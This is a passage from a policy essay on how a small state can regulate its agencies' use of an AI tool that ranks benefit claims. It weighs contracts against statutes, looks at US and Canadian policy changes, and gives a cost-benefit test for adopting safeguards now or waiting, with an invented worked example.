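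| Appeal | A review inside the agency | A new right that courts or tribunals will enforce |
| Prohibition | A ban on purchase and use by agencies | A ban on private use, with penalties |

The middle column covers a lot of government use of AI. This supports the argument that what a rule does matters more than its legal form, which *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) calls "functional equivalence". The paper draws on 327 official documents from four forums of governments, including ASEAN and the African Union. To reduce bias, for instance, the EU relies on legal compliance, while ASEAN uses voluntary standards and notices to users.

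Their documents show that governments name the same problems and propose different tools. They do not show that the tools work equally well.

The argument also fails when a safeguard has to survive a change of government. Gaikwad and colleagues trace this in American federal policy. In December 2020 the government required agencies to list their uses of AI. A 2024 memorandum added notice to the public, a chance to opt out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the lists, human oversight and appeal, but dropped notice and the opt-out without Congress having to change a law.

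A contract also can't do everything a right can. It is between the agency and the supplier, so in many legal systems the deckhand could not sue over a breach. The agency may not enforce it either if it doesn't want to admit that its tool is faulty. A statute can give the claimant a remedy that doesn't depend on the agency's cooperation.

A statute can also grant rights that people can't enforce in court themselves. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026. The new law will let people learn about certain automated decisions, correct errors and ask for human review, but only the attorney general can enforce it in court. In a small state, the attorney general might also be the government's lawyer, and so might have to choose between the claimant and the agency that made the decision.

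### The case for waiting

The templates a small state might import keep changing. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) describes how Canadian officials repeatedly revised the assessment's questions, requirements and scoring after 2019, and reports that they call it a work in progress. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes one set of changes that required departments to publish the assessment and the outside experts' findings before launch. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records that the directive changed again in June 2025, when the government added more detailed questions. A ministry that copied the questionnaire early would have missed these improvements or had to repeat the work.

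Some changes to American documents have little to do with safety. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework, which NIST is now revising. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump ordered federal departments to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. A small state that had built its rules on American documents would have to decide whether to adopt such changes.

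Waiting also lets a small state learn from larger governments' mistakes. Canada has had years to learn which questions departments can answer, and most small states had not yet copied the EU's law when the EU found out that the technical standards would be late. Early rules can also be hard to remove once officials have built routines around them. A government that acts early may entrench weak measures, but one that waits for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report.

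### The case against waiting

Agencies sign contracts whether or not better templates are available. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) explains that leaving a cloud supplier can require rewriting software, moving large amounts of data, replacing login and monitoring services, and retraining staff. Tran uses "retained option value" to mean the practical alternatives that remain after a government commits to a technology. If the benefits agency signs a five-year contract with no right to its logs or data, it may still have full legal authority over the service but no affordable way to change it.

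Delay also lets harm continue. A person who waits five months for income support suffers hardship that better rules two years later will not undo. The ministry may save nothing by delaying, because it will have to correct the old decisions as well as introduce the safeguard.

Nor will waiting for larger governments show whether a model ranks local fishing crews fairly, which takes a local test.

Xavier proposes that public bodies act on the evidence they have, decide in advance what would trigger stricter controls, and review the rules every three or six months. Nobody has tested this proposal, and a quarterly review would be too much for many small ministries. A yearly review, timed to precede contract renewals, would still set an end date for any decision to wait.

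### A simple test

Officials can compare adopting a safeguard now with adopting it in T years. They should adopt now if:

T(sH − K) > pR

- H is the yearly harm from the system without the safeguard.
- s is the share of that harm the safeguard would prevent.
- K is the yearly cost of running it.
- p is the chance that the template changes before the T years are up.
- R is the cost of redoing the work if it does.

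Each year of earlier adoption prevents harm worth sH and costs K, so adopting T years earlier gains T(sH − K). But the government may then have to redo the work, at an expected cost of pR. It pays the initial set-up cost whether it adopts now or later, so the comparison can leave that cost out if prices stay the same.

Suppose the benefits agency is deciding whether to add a second check on low-ranked claims now or wait two years. All the figures here are invented. The harm is $2 million a year, and the check costs $0.25 million a year. There is a 50% chance that the template changes, in which case redoing the work would cost $0.4 million.

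| Share of harm prevented | Gain from two earlier years | Expected cost of redoing the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 × (0.6 − 0.25) = $0.7 million | $0.2 million | Adopt now |
| 15% | 2 × (0.3 − 0.25) = $0.1 million | $0.2 million | Wait |
| 10% | 2 × (0.2 − 0.25) = −$0.1 million | $0.2 million | Wait |

The result is "wait" at both 15% and 10%, but for different reasons. At 15%, the check is worth having, but the agency should wait until the template stops changing much. At 10%, the check costs more each year than it saves, so waiting will help only if it becomes cheaper or better. The agency should probably look for another safeguard.

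Almost nobody has measured s for any of these safeguards. Officials can get around this by working out how large it would have to be:

s > (K + pR/T) / H

With the same figures, the answer is 17.5%. A caseworker who has read a sample of low-ranked claims may be able to judge whether a second reader would catch more than about one-sixth of the harm, even if no study can give an exact figure.

The legal form affects the result through R. Suppose the check would prevent 30% of the harm, but the government put it in a statute that would cost $1.5 million to revise. The expected cost of redoing the work would rise to $0.75 million, just above the $0.7 million gain, so the answer would change to "wait". An instruction or contract is cheaper to revise, which is a good reason to start with one, but it is also easier to abandon, and the formula doesn't include that.

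The test leaves out other things that could change the decision:

- **Rights.** If the law entitles claimants to a fair hearing, the agency must provide one even when the sum comes out negative.
- **Who pays.** The agency bears K and R, while claimants bear most of H. An agency that counted only its own costs would nearly always wait.
- **Rare disasters.** A 1% yearly chance of a $50 million failure adds only $0.5 million to H. A small state might struggle to recover from such a failure, and nobody can estimate the 1% with much confidence.
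- **Deadlines.** If the agency will sign a long contract next month, waiting two years may mean losing the safeguard until the contract ends.
- **Staff.** A safeguard can pass the test and still need the only official who could run it.

### Thirty days of one official's time

Suppose the ministry has one official who can spend 30 working days a year on the ranking tool. An invented budget might look like this:

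| Work in the first year | Days |
|---|---|
| Complete and negotiate the contract clauses | 8 |
| Write a notice to claimants and arrange for a reviewer | 4 |
| List the agency's systems | 2 |
| Set up a contact for incidents | 1 |
| Test the tool on past claims, and again after an update | 10 |
| Complete a ten-question assessment | 5 |

The contract comes first because its signature sets the deadline. The official should set the pass mark for the test at the same time and finish the test before caseworkers start using the tool. With only 15 days, the agency could complete the first four items and use the contract clauses to make the supplier run the test on its premises, but an official would still have to choose the claims and read the results.

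The budget would not cover a full set of Canadian assessments or an ISO certificate, and the ministry can postpone both without losing much. It can also wait to copy a broad law on private companies' AI, unless it already knows of a specific harm that existing law does not cover.

The register should show whether the government needs to legislate sooner. If the agency cannot say who has the power to correct a ranking, or if the law gives claimants no way to challenge a delay, an instruction may not be enough. Parliament could amend the benefits law, without mentioning AI, to let people appeal when a claim has waited too long. The deckhand could then appeal a delay regardless of whether a model, a caseworker or a lost file had caused it.
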